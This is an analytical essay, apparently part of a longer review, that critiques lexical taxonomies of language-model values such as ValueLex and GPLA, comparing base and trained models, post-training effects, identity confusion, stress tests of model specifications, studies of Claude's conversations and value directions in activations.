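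Some acts will still require judgement, such as whether an explanation was fair to both sides. Romer and Revelle describe an ideal procedure in which each observer scores only one category. They thought it might be utopian because it would take so many observers. It is practical with language models, since any number of people or programs can read the same transcript. A judge's beliefs about what goes with fairness could then not affect the scores for other categories.

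Before looking at the results, the researcher would compute embeddings for the descriptions of the acts and publish the correlations predicted from meaning alone. The interesting findings would be the departures from those predictions. For example, a correlation between standing by a correct answer under pressure and asking before deleting files, two acts whose descriptions have little in common, would be a machine counterpart to the link between insomnia and physical complaints.

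## The charge that the taxonomies describe assistant training text

Even if the measurements were not circular, they could still measure the wrong thing. Developers train assistants to be accurate, helpful and fair, and the same training teaches a model to describe itself in those words. A critic can therefore read ValueLex's dimensions of Competence, Character and Integrity as a description of how assistants speak in their role. A bank clerk who has just finished an induction course will repeat its message that integrity and service matter, but we can't tell from this what the clerk would do after finding an error in the bank's favour.

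If the charge is right, models without assistant training should generate different value terms. Biedma and colleagues compared the terms from models with and without this training, although they did not present the comparison as a test of the charge.

### What base models list as their values

They put base models through the same procedure as the others. Their list of models labels seven of the 32 as pretrained only: two versions of GPT-3, two sizes each of LLaMA 2 and Baichuan, and Google's PaLM 2. The two runs compare as follows:

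| | Base models | Trained assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Model subjects | 183 | 525 |
| Value words collected | 11,652 | 43,884 |
| Distinct words | 564 | 197 |
| Average uses of each distinct word | 21 | 223 |

The assistants produced nearly four times as many words as the base models, but only about a third as many distinct ones. A larger collection normally contains more distinct words, so the difference is greater than it looks.

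The words themselves also differ. These examples come from the partial lists that Biedma and colleagues published, loosely grouped by subject:

| Base models | Trained assistants |
|---|---|
| family, marriage, community | friendliness, empathy, kindness |
| faith, religion, loyalty | integrity, transparency, honesty |
| money, work, power | accuracy, efficiency, professionalism |
| art, leisure, uniqueness | clear, helpful, user-friendly |

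The two sets of words overlap somewhat. "Freedom" is on the base models' list and also belongs to Character in the assistants' taxonomy. But the base models' words mostly name things people want in their own lives, while the assistants' words would suit a job reference for a good employee.

The base models' words gave four dimensions instead of three. Biedma and colleagues compare these four to the two oppositions in Schwartz's theory, openness to change against conservation and self-transcendence against self-enhancement. They conclude that models without fine-tuning retain more of the human values in their training text.

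This is fairly good evidence that post-training supplies much of the vocabulary behind Competence and Integrity. The evidence is weaker because most of the base models and assistants are different models from different developers. The researchers included the smaller LLaMA 2 and Baichuan models as both base models and assistants, so they could have compared four base models with the assistants made from them, but they do not report that comparison.

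### Weaknesses of the base-model run

The 183 subjects are seven models run with different settings, so the effective sample is not much larger than seven. All but PaLM 2 have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and all are now old.

Some of the 564 words may also be noise. When Biedma and colleagues gave a LLaMA 2 base model the opening "I", it wrote about owning 16 gigabytes of computer memory and wondering whether to upgrade. A base model asked to list its values continues the text as a web page might, and that page could be a self-help exercise or a company's mission statement. "Visionary" and "empowerment" look like words from a mission statement. The list also contains "cherish", which isn't the name of a value. The greater variety could therefore mean that base models have absorbed a wider range of human values, or only that their output strays further from the question.

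The resemblance to Schwartz's theory is also hard to assess, because Biedma and colleagues publish no loadings for the base-model dimensions and no measure of how well those dimensions fit his circle of values. If GPT-4 named these clusters, as it did in the main run, it may have taken the labels from Schwartz's theory, which it had learned in training.

The results of the sentence-completion test are ambiguous. Base models had neutral scores, instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher, and models with preference training scored higher still, as expected if the charge is true. But the test measured Competence, Character and Integrity, which came from the assistants' words, so a model that cared only about family and faith could have had neutral scores on nearly everything.

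The sentence openings also favoured assistants. The researchers adapted a test designed for people, partly to draw out the dimensions they had already found. The 50 openings include "My data", "My responses" and "Other LLMs", and few human writers in a base model's training text would have written much about other LLMs.

Biedma and colleagues take the neutral scores to mean that base models have no significant value orientation, which seems to conflict with their claim that these models capture human values. Both could be true if a base model can write as a monk on one occasion and as a banker on the next, because its average score would be neutral even though each voice had definite values. The four dimensions would then describe the people in the training text rather than any values the model itself holds.

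### How the questions address the model

The wording of ValueLex's questions gives the charge more support. Eight of the 15 address the respondent as an LLM or a language model. One is about the values behind the respondent's "function and purpose", so a natural answer would list the virtues of a tool.

Only two of the other seven questions are neutral enough to put to a person unchanged. Four ask about the respondent's "responses" or "operational framework", and one asks what words would describe its value system "if you were to have one".

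A person might answer in the same way. A nurse asked what she values as a nurse will probably mention patience and hygiene before her children. We would not conclude that she cares more about hygiene than about her children, and a psychologist who asked only this question could not claim to have found her value system.

The wording of the questions could affect the dimensions as well as the vocabulary, because ValueLex derives its dimensions from which words appear together. Suppose questions about a language model's function bring out "accuracy" and "efficiency", while questions about virtues bring out "kindness" and "patience". "Accuracy" and "efficiency" would then appear together even if every model gave the same answer to each question, because the answers would differ only between questions.

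Biedma and colleagues could check this with the data they have. Their first question asks for the words that best represent the model's value system, and their third is almost the same but adds "as an LLM". If "accuracy" and "transparency" were much more common in answers to the third question, part of the taxonomy would come from addressing the model as an LLM.

The questions cannot be the whole explanation, though. The researchers say they used the same procedure for the base models. Those models were presumably given the same eight references to language models, yet their output included religion and marriage. A model apparently has to learn the assistant role before such a question can elicit it.

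Ye and colleagues avoided leading questions about values in GPLA by asking models for advice instead. But they included only instruction-tuned models, and nearly all of their steering prompts told the model to answer as an AI assistant. Advising a stranger is also one of the main things assistants learn to do, and they learn to do it in a considerate register that takes care to mention both sides. Social Responsibility, the largest factor in GPLA, may partly reflect how thoroughly each subject adopted that register. Risk-Taking is harder to explain this way, because few developers would teach an assistant to describe itself as bold.

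### What post-training changes

Word lists from different models can only suggest where values come from. Following the same model through training is more informative. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They treated the positions a model took on questions like whether a country should stop immigration as its values. At intervals during post-training, they asked each model 550 such questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed.

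Instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, had a large effect. The researchers used two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (artificial tasks with model answers). Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability had roughly reached its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

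The difference comes from the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. The models seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality along with its helpfulness.

Preference training with standard datasets usually changed a model's positions much less. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mainly in style, so a model learns little about which position to take. There were exceptions, including one method that raised support on climate change by 0.27. Some methods could also move a model's positions substantially when the researchers used a dataset they had built with answers on opposite sides.

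Post-training can also weaken values that a model already has. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with models that had learned compassion for animals in a stage between the main pretraining and post-training. They then post-trained some of the models for general helpfulness and others for coding. On a test of compassion for animals, the coding group scored higher than the helpfulness group, by 32 percentage points on English questions and 26 points in other languages. So a survey of finished assistants may miss values that were present earlier and that different post-training would have preserved.

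These results support the critic's view of where assistants' values come from, but they count against the idea that post-training teaches models only how to talk about themselves. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, the models' answers about immigration changed even though nobody asked them to describe their values.

### What remains from pretraining

Post-training builds on a model that has already been pretrained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score possible answers during preference training. Developers make a reward model by adapting an existing language model. The researchers had ten reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?"

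Reward models built on Llama tended to rank words about personal agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher, while those built on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love", higher. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The researchers found the same contrast in the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. They also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted.

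This is the best evidence against the view that assistant training determines everything. It concerns value words specifically, and it shows a difference between models that exists before post-training and remains afterward.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining the models' internals. The study compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions and looked for internal directions that correspond to the five categories of Moral Foundations Theory. All seven base models had a separate direction for each category, and post-training strengthened or weakened these directions differently in different model families. However, the criteria for a separate direction were lenient, and one was a score above 0.55 on a measure where chance gives 0.5. A model also needs to distinguish talk of loyalty from talk of fairness to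 predict text, whether or not it values either.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* also compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, on Schwartz's ten values. Instruction tuning moved every model's values and made its answers less varied, which fits the drop from 564 distinct words to 197 in ValueLex. But the direction of the change depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, while the earlier Llama models moved in a considerably different direction. If all developers were teaching one standard set of assistant values, their models should have moved in more similar directions.

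### Developers' own lists of values

Some developers publish guidelines for how their assistants should behave. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume an objective point of view, have no agenda of their own, respect the letter and spirit of instructions, and stay within certain bounds. It also stresses factual accuracy and reliability.

Much of this has a counterpart in the taxonomies. ValueLex puts accuracy and reliability under Competence, and "unbiased", which is close to having no agenda, under Integrity. GPLA puts objectivity under Rationality, and its Rule-Following resembles staying within bounds. A critic could say that the researchers have indirectly rediscovered the developers' instructions.

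That version of the Model Spec is a year newer than ValueLex, so it cannot be the source of ValueLex's words. But developers were using written principles in training by 2022, when Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI. Such principles have drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Documents of this kind, and the judgements of people who rate answers, probably contributed to the shared vocabulary, though nobody has traced individual value words back to them.

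If the source were only such a document, a taxonomy would add little, since anyone could read the document instead. Finding where the taxonomy and the document disagree would still be useful. For example, courage and creativity belong to or lie close to GPLA's Risk-Taking factor, but neither is prominent among the principles above.

### Assistants that give another company's name

Models sometimes describe themselves in words that fit a different assistant. The clearest cases involve names. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found identity confusion in about 26% of the 27 models studied. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey, found that more than a third of 102 models identified themselves as another company's model at least once. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

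A later survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, put short questions about identity to 190 models in eight languages. About 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, usually ChatGPT or Claude. This sounds like a sharp increase, but each model had 320 chances to make a mistake. A model that gives a wrong name only 0.3% of the time will do so at least once in 320 answers with a probability of

1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 0.62

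Across all models, about 8% of answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time. Models that reason before they answer may do better. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials.

Even models that correctly name their family seem to get little else about themselves right. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that recent Claude and OpenAI models cannot identify their own version and estimate their abilities badly. Letting them test themselves with web access and code barely changed their estimates. He suggests that their answers about themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from evidence of their own behaviour.

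If this is true of abilities, it could also be true of values. A model that lists "transparency" may be repeating training text about assistants in general. Models' mistakes about their own names make this plausible but don't prove it, because a model could get its name wrong and still describe its values correctly.

An assistant's words can reach another model through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both surveys of names mention distillation as a possible reason that models give the wrong name. It would explain why Kimi models that give a wrong name nearly always say Claude. It less naturally explains why Claude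 Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT and DeepSeek in answers to different questions in Chinese.

The other route is the web, where people posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers after its release in late 2022. Developers collected some of these answers as pretraining text. According to the two surveys, early assistants called themselves ChatGPT because their training text contained no other example of an AI assistant. Newer text contains many examples, so the names assistants mistakenly give themselves have become more varied. This explanation isn't based on a measurement of the text, but it fits the pattern of names.

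Assistant text on the web also complicates the comparison with base models. The training data of a recent base model includes many assistants' descriptions of themselves, so the model may continue a question about an LLM's values with "accuracy" and "helpfulness" even before post-training. If someone repeated ValueLex with current base models and found words closer to the assistants', this would not refute the charge.

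The age of the base models in ValueLex is therefore partly an advantage. GPT-3 appeared before ChatGPT, so its training data can have included little text by modern assistants. Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues studied may have acquired some of their preferences from assistant text on the web, although it is not obvious why this would make one prefer freedom and the other love. A researcher could separate the influence of assistant text from that of other text by training two small base models on the same data, adding assistant text to only one, and asking both for value words.

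### Why the assistant may be the right thing to study

A defender can accept most of this evidence but deny that it is a problem. People ask assistants, not base models, for medical information or help with a contract, so the assistant's values are the ones that affect them. Ye and colleagues give this reason for choosing instruction-tuned models.

Another argument is that post-training produces the first thing stable enough to have values, rather than hiding a model's real values behind politeness. A base model takes on whatever voice fits the text, so it is unclear whose values a researcher would be measuring, whereas an assistant is fairly steady.

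I think this answers the charge about the choice of subject, but it doesn't justify relying on self-descriptions. If what matters is how assistants treat people, a taxonomy should describe what they do, and the earlier comparison by Contreras found almost no relation between how models described themselves and how people rated their behaviour. The argument therefore supports GPLA more than ValueLex.

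Another reply is that people also learn their values from others. A nurse may first read about confidentiality in a training manual, but if she later keeps a patient's secret when it would be easier to tell, confidentiality is really her value. Likewise, the origin of a model's values doesn't make them unreal.

This reply is correct, and the critic should drop any claim that values from post-training are fake. The critic can still question whether the words a model lists are evidence of its values. If a course taught the nurse to recite the word "confidentiality", she would say it whether or not she kept secrets. Likewise, developers' examples would lead a model to list "honesty" whether or not it was honest. To find out whether it is, a researcher has to look at cases where honesty has a downside.

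### How assistants differ when values conflict

If the taxonomies recorded only a register that assistants share, assistants should behave alike when they have to choose between values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values in the earlier study of Claude's conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats.

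Twelve assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and scored the answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so high disagreement means that at least two assistants are three or more points apart.

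Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two assistants, and over 70,000 produced it among most of the assistants. For example, when a student asked for the code for an assignment due the next day, three Claude models offered to teach the student instead, unlike most of the other assistants.

The models differed partly by developer. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's to efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini to emotional depth. These resemble ValueLex's Integrity, Competence and Character, so ValueLex may have found a real pattern in how assistants differ, even if its method was poor. With so few developers, the match could easily be a coincidence.

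OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 scenarios, after removing near-duplicates, in which five of them disagreed strongly. In 82% of a sample of these scenarios, at least one of the five failed a check against the Spec, compared with 24% of scenarios in general. Some of the Spec's principles conflict, such as assuming that users mean well and avoiding possible harm. Models can get a common vocabulary from the document and still resolve such conflicts differently.

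The figures overstate how much assistants differ in daily use, because the researchers designed the requests to force hard choices and made many of the requests more extreme. Claude 4 Opus also scored the answers, including its own. Still, this much disagreement would be hard to explain if all the assistants had learned only the same script.

Assistants also remain distinguishable in trivial matters. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a method that uses 40 one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color" to identify which of 94 models gave them. It is right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The models mostly agree on these questions, but each has some unusual answers that it repeats. A favourite colour is not a value, so this result shows only that similar training leaves room for individual habits.

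### An assistant role or language models in general

These replies support the claim that the taxonomies describe the values of assistants. Both teams make a larger claim, because they write about the values of large language models in general. Evidence that assistants have real values, or that they differ from one another, doesn't show that the values of other language models have the same dimensions. The two claims are easy to confuse because nearly every language model that the public uses is an assistant.

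ValueLex's base-model run counts against the larger claim. Biedma and colleagues set out to find values unique to language models, which include base models. If Competence, Character and Integrity came from being a machine that learns from text, they should have appeared at least as clearly in base models. But the distinctive dimensions appeared only in models that people had trained for a particular job.

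The same problem affects their suggestion that the three dimensions don't conflict because language models lack personal motivations and a social life. Base models also lack both, yet Biedma and colleagues describe the base models' dimensions in terms of Schwartz's oppositions. A simpler explanation is that developers train assistants to be competent, kind and honest all at once.

The preference for freedom or love that Christian and colleagues traced to pretrained models offers some support for the larger claim. Agency overlaps somewhat with Competence, and relationships with Character, so part of ValueLex's structure might exist before the assistant role. But the researchers took the categories of agency and relationships from human psychology and compared only two families of models. Their result also suggests a dimension that models share with people rather than one unique to models.

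GPLA provides no evidence for or against this charge, because Ye and colleagues left out base models. They could test it by scoring base models' continuations of ordinary text, or text that the same assistants write as characters who are not assistants, and checking whether the five factors reappear.

A regulator comparing customer-service chatbots could reasonably start from a taxonomy of assistant values, but a studio training a base model to play the villains in a game could not assume that the same dimensions apply. Even for assistants, the taxonomy would need updating whenever developers changed what they train assistants to do. Biedma and colleagues themselves say that establishing the dimensions should not be a one-time exercise.

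## Grounds for a machine value taxonomy other than the lexical hypothesis

A taxonomy can be worth keeping even if the argument that led to it fails. Post offices devised postcodes to sort letters, but insurers also use them to set premiums because they help predict claims. The lexical hypothesis would justify a taxonomy by its origin rather than its usefulness, since the reason to trust the dimensions is how the words behind them came to exist. If that reason is weak for machines, researchers could appeal to a theory of values, successful predictions, records of real conversations, or what happens inside the networks.

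### Schwartz and De Raad on theory and words

In their study of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish value words, De Raad and colleagues criticised Schwartz's circle as a fixed framework that cannot capture what is particular to a culture. They thought it gave too much room to security and too little to beauty. Schwartz replied in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* that they had confused his theory with his questionnaires. He claimed that any value people name will have a place on the circle, even though the theory isn't meant to list every value. As evidence, he cited Borg, Dobewall and Aavik, who found the circle in answers to an Estonian questionnaire that came from a lexical study.

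Schwartz then argued that the lexical approach has its own gaps. People put security above other motives when they feel even moderately threatened, yet none of the components in the three-country study was about security. The only word that referred to it directly came 43rd in a list of words for competence and self-realization. He also objected that the components were mixtures. One part of the status and prestige component, for example, combined "aesthetics" with comfort, consumption and sexuality. Saucier similarly calls lexical personality factors "collages" of finer components. De Raad and colleagues could compare the countries only on words that all three languages shared, so they had to drop most of what was unique to each.

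De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, answered each of these points and compared how well the two approaches cover the domain of values. Their underlying worry is that theorists find only what their theory allows for, and *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* gives the same reason for starting from data.

The missing security component illustrates a risk of studying machines through words. A component needs several words whose ratings rise and fall together, so a value with only one word can't form one, however much people care about it. The same could happen with a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Safety researchers consider this willingness very important, but English has few words for it apart from their own term, "corrigibility". A theorist could add it to the list directly,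 but De Raad's worry is more pressing for machines, because theorists know much less about them than about people and so are more likely to leave something out.

### Whether a circle of human motives applies to machines

Schwartz's claim that every value has a place on the circle holds for machines only if their motives conflict in the same ways as ours. He derives the values from three human requirements, the needs of organisms, of interaction and of groups, but not every value depends on all three. In a table by Knoppen and Saris, benevolence comes from all three, while stimulation comes from the organism alone. A language model is not an organism that needs excitement, so the derivation gives no reason to expect stimulation among its values. There is more reason to expect conformity, because a model that works with people or other models has to coordinate with them. Part of the circle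 may therefore apply to machines, but the theory does not guarantee that the remaining values would keep their order without the others.

If models have inherited human motives from text, Schwartz's whole circle of values could still apply to them. The evidence from Rozen and colleagues is mixed, because the human structure appeared only when models were playing people or had been given a value to pursue.

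Researchers can score models on Schwartz's values without first justifying a value taxonomy for machines. *Do LLMs Have Values?* calculated the same ten scores for 106 models and about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. Because a model's answers varied with context, the paper treated each model as a cloud of answers and measured how far it was from each country's cloud. The squared distance is the squared gap between the two averages plus a term for the difference in spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even the nearest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the gap between averages. Many models also varied less than the population of any country.

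This is good evidence that models answer value surveys differently from people. It doesn't show that Schwartz's ten values are the right ones for machines, because the method gives ten scores to anything that can answer the questions. The scores can also be hard to interpret. Commercial models were mostly closest to a group of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. A high stimulation score means that a person wants an exciting life, but it is unclear what it means for a chatbot.

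A theorist might do better to repeat Schwartz's derivation with requirements that apply to machines. An assistant has to do what its users ask, stay within its developer's limits, and avoid harming other people. A theory derived from these requirements would predict, for instance, that deference to users conflicts with caution, and researchers could test that prediction. But people impose these requirements on the machine, so the theory would explain what makes an assistant acceptable, which could differ from what the assistant pursues.

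### How well GPLA's factors predict anything

Ye and colleagues offer another kind of support for their five factors. They compared them with Schwartz's values on three tests, using both his ten values and his four broader groups:

| | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values | GPLA's five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
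| Accuracy in predicting which model is safer | 81 ± 15% | 74 ± 16% | 87 ± 9% |
| Harmlessness after training | not tested | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training | not tested | 2.13 | 2.16 |

The first two rows come from a confirmatory factor analysis. The researchers specify in advance which values belong to which factor, then calculate how well this arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) is

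CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

where χ² measures the misfit of the arrangement and χ₀² the misfit of a model in which no two values are correlated. The degrees of freedom, df and df₀, are the amounts of misfit that chance alone would be expected to produce. A CFI of 0.68 means that the five factors remove 68% of the excess misfit. The other measure, RMSEA, is based on the misfit per degree of freedom.

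Psychologists usually look for a CFI of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, with an RMSEA below 0.08 or 0.06. None of the three systems comes close to meeting these thresholds. GPLA has the best CFI but a slightly worse RMSEA than the others, so these indices don't show that it fits better overall.

The comparison was also uneven. Ye and colleagues did not measure Schwartz's values with his own questions. They used an embedding model to assign GPLA's values to his categories by similarity of meaning, so a poor fit could be the fault of the assignment. His categories also seem to have had a harder task. Ye and colleagues report two further measures of fit, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each number it has to estimate. If there are k such numbers and n subjects, then

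BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2)

With 693 subjects, the published difference of 1,144 for Schwartz's four groups implies that k, the number of estimated parameters, is about 252. The difference of 880 for GPLA implies about 194. A standard factor model estimates a loading and an error for each value, plus a correlation for each pair of factors. Four factors and 123 values therefore require 2 × 123 + 6 = 252 parameters, while five factors and 92 values require 2 × 92 + 10 = 194. So Schwartz's groups appear to have had to explain all 123 values, while GPLA had to explain only the 92 left after Ye and colleagues dropped those that didn't clearly fit GPLA's factors.

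The safety test is more promising. Ye and colleagues gave models prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of tests for unsafe behaviour, and scored the values in their answers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from those values which of two models had the better safety score. GPLA had the highest accuracy, 87% compared with 50% for guessing, but the margins of error overlap a great deal.

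The test also takes its value scores and safety scores from the same benchmark's prompts. A model that refuses to help with a weapon will probably mention responsibility, so the same response would raise both its safety score and its Social Responsibility score. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that safer models scored higher on Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality, while less safe models scored higher on Risk-Taking and Self-Competence. A more demanding test would measure the values in a model's ordinary career advice and use them to predict how it handles dangerous requests.

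For the third test, Ye and colleagues used data on which answers people prefer to set a target score for each value, then trained a model to give answers that scored close to those targets. The answers were slightly more harmless and helpful when the targets were based on GPLA's values instead of Schwartz's. The gain in helpfulness was only 0.03, and Ye and colleagues give no margin of error for either gain.

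If GPLA clearly won all three tests in a later study, that would be a good reason to use the five factors, but it wouldn't show that the important differences between models become encoded in words. The factors could predict safety because cautious answers read differently from reckless ones, and a list of values drawn up by a committee might capture that equally well. Schwartz's four groups, which came from theory, already reach 81%. Success also wouldn't show that the taxonomy is complete, which is the main thing the lexical hypothesis is supposed to provide. A taxonomy can predict safety very well and still leave out every value that has no bearing on safety.

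### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also study what models do when people use them. For *Values in the Wild*, a team at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response required significant interpretation rather than mainly stating facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values Claude showed in each, including unstated ones. For example, if a user complained about a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked.

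This produced the 3,307 values and five top-level groups described earlier. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%. Many values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

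If a community has a word for a value, a lexical researcher treats that as evidence that the value matters. The Anthropic team instead counted how often a value seemed to guide a response, so they did not need to assume that Claude's vocabulary was complete. They also avoided self-reports and steering prompts. For a developer who wants to know what an assistant does for its users, this is a much better starting point than asking the assistant to describe itself.

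A frequent value isn't necessarily an important one, and a value that matters only in emergencies would hardly appear at all. If more people asked about relationships, "healthy boundaries" would appear more often without any change in Claude. Some of the values Claude showed may also have come from users, since in about a fifth of the conversations where it supported a value the user had expressed, it showed the same value.

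The study shares other problems with the lexical taxonomies. The team grouped the values with k-means on embeddings, as in ValueLex, so the five groups also reflect the meanings of the names. They acknowledge that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in another Claude's answers because its own training emphasised it. They also note that many of the values fit under "helpful, honest and harmless", the framework behind Claude's training, so the results describe an assistant in its role. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the taxonomy to classify models' moral reasoning, but warns that it captures human-favoured values from chats with a single model family.

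The list can be used to find conflicts that developers' guidelines do not settle, even if its five groups are arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues could use it this way because, as Anthropic notes, it is far more detailed than a typical model specification.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* replaced grouping by meaning with a statistical method. The researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark each of the 339 values as present or absent. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, they looked for the dimensions that best summarised which values appeared together:

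| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization |

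This is much closer to the calculation in a lexical study, except that the cases are conversations instead of people or models. The axes therefore describe how Claude's conversations differ from one another. Together they account for only 15% of the variation, and the differences between models are small. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If both models' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

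The results also disagree with GPLA, which puts accuracy and transparency under Social Responsibility, along with empathy. In Claude's conversations, accuracy and transparency are at the opposite end from warmth. Both findings could be correct, because a model that is more empathetic than others might also be more accurate, and still have to choose between comforting someone and correcting them in a particular conversation. The conversations are better evidence of how values conflict.

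Some of the older problems remain. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labelling was done by Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under study. The two ends of an axis are not always opposites, since depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation. Anthropic presents the axes as patterns in Claude's responses and does not attribute values to Claude as an agent. It also points out that the model profiles match what users and staff say about the models, but reports from staff who helped shape a model's character are not independent evidence.

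### Values in a model's activations

The remaining approach is to examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can average the activations for each of two kinds of answer and subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with the difference. If values have such directions, the angles between them might reveal a structure that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

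Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found directions in models' activations for Schwartz's ten values. They had models answer 26,334 real user requests, once without special instructions and once with a prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers computed a direction from each set. Adding a direction to a model's activations made it express the value more strongly, even in other languages. On a separate test of power-seeking behaviour, adding the direction for power raised the scores and adding the one for benevolence lowered them. These results show that the directions affect what the model does, which is an advantage over word lists.

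For each value, Han and colleagues then found the direction that the prompted and unprompted answers had in common. The ten shared directions formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle. Two components explained 72.5% of the variance among them, compared with 22% if it had been spread evenly over the nine possible components. The directions matched his four broad groups fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7.

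This doesn't confirm that Schwartz's theory is the right one for machines. Han and colleagues started from his ten values, so they could not have discovered an eleventh. Some of the structure could also have come from GPT-4o-mini's labels, just as some of the structure in GPLA could have come from ValueLlama's scores.

Han and colleagues also subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, which they interpret as a general tendency to comply with instructions. Nearly all of GPLA's subjects had a prompt naming a value, so some of the variation among them may reflect how strictly each model follows its prompt.

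In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from characters rather than a list of values. They had three models play 275 characters and answer the same 240 questions in each role. A principal component analysis of the activations gave a first component that was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran from flippant and bitter to methodical and calm.

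The largest difference among a model's characters seems to be how much they resemble the assistant. This may be a problem for GPLA, because the contrast between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following might partly measure how far a steering prompt has moved a model from its usual role. Ye and colleagues could check this in the models whose activations are available by calculating each subject's position on the axis, removing its effect from the value scores, and seeing whether the two factors are still opposed.

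Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical components in the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that the components come from pretraining. But the base model was processing answers that the instruction-tuned version had written. It may have represented the difference between a consultant's prose and a ghost's without being disposed to write like either. The list of characters came from Claude Sonnet 4, and a list with fewer fantastical characters and more professional ones might have given a different first component. Pruning a word list raises the same problem, since the choice of words can affect which components emerge.

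Activations can only partly check word-based taxonomies, because researchers still use words to choose what to look for and to sort what they find. A network may also represent two values similarly only because their names have similar meanings. To rule that out, researchers need to change a model and see what else changes.

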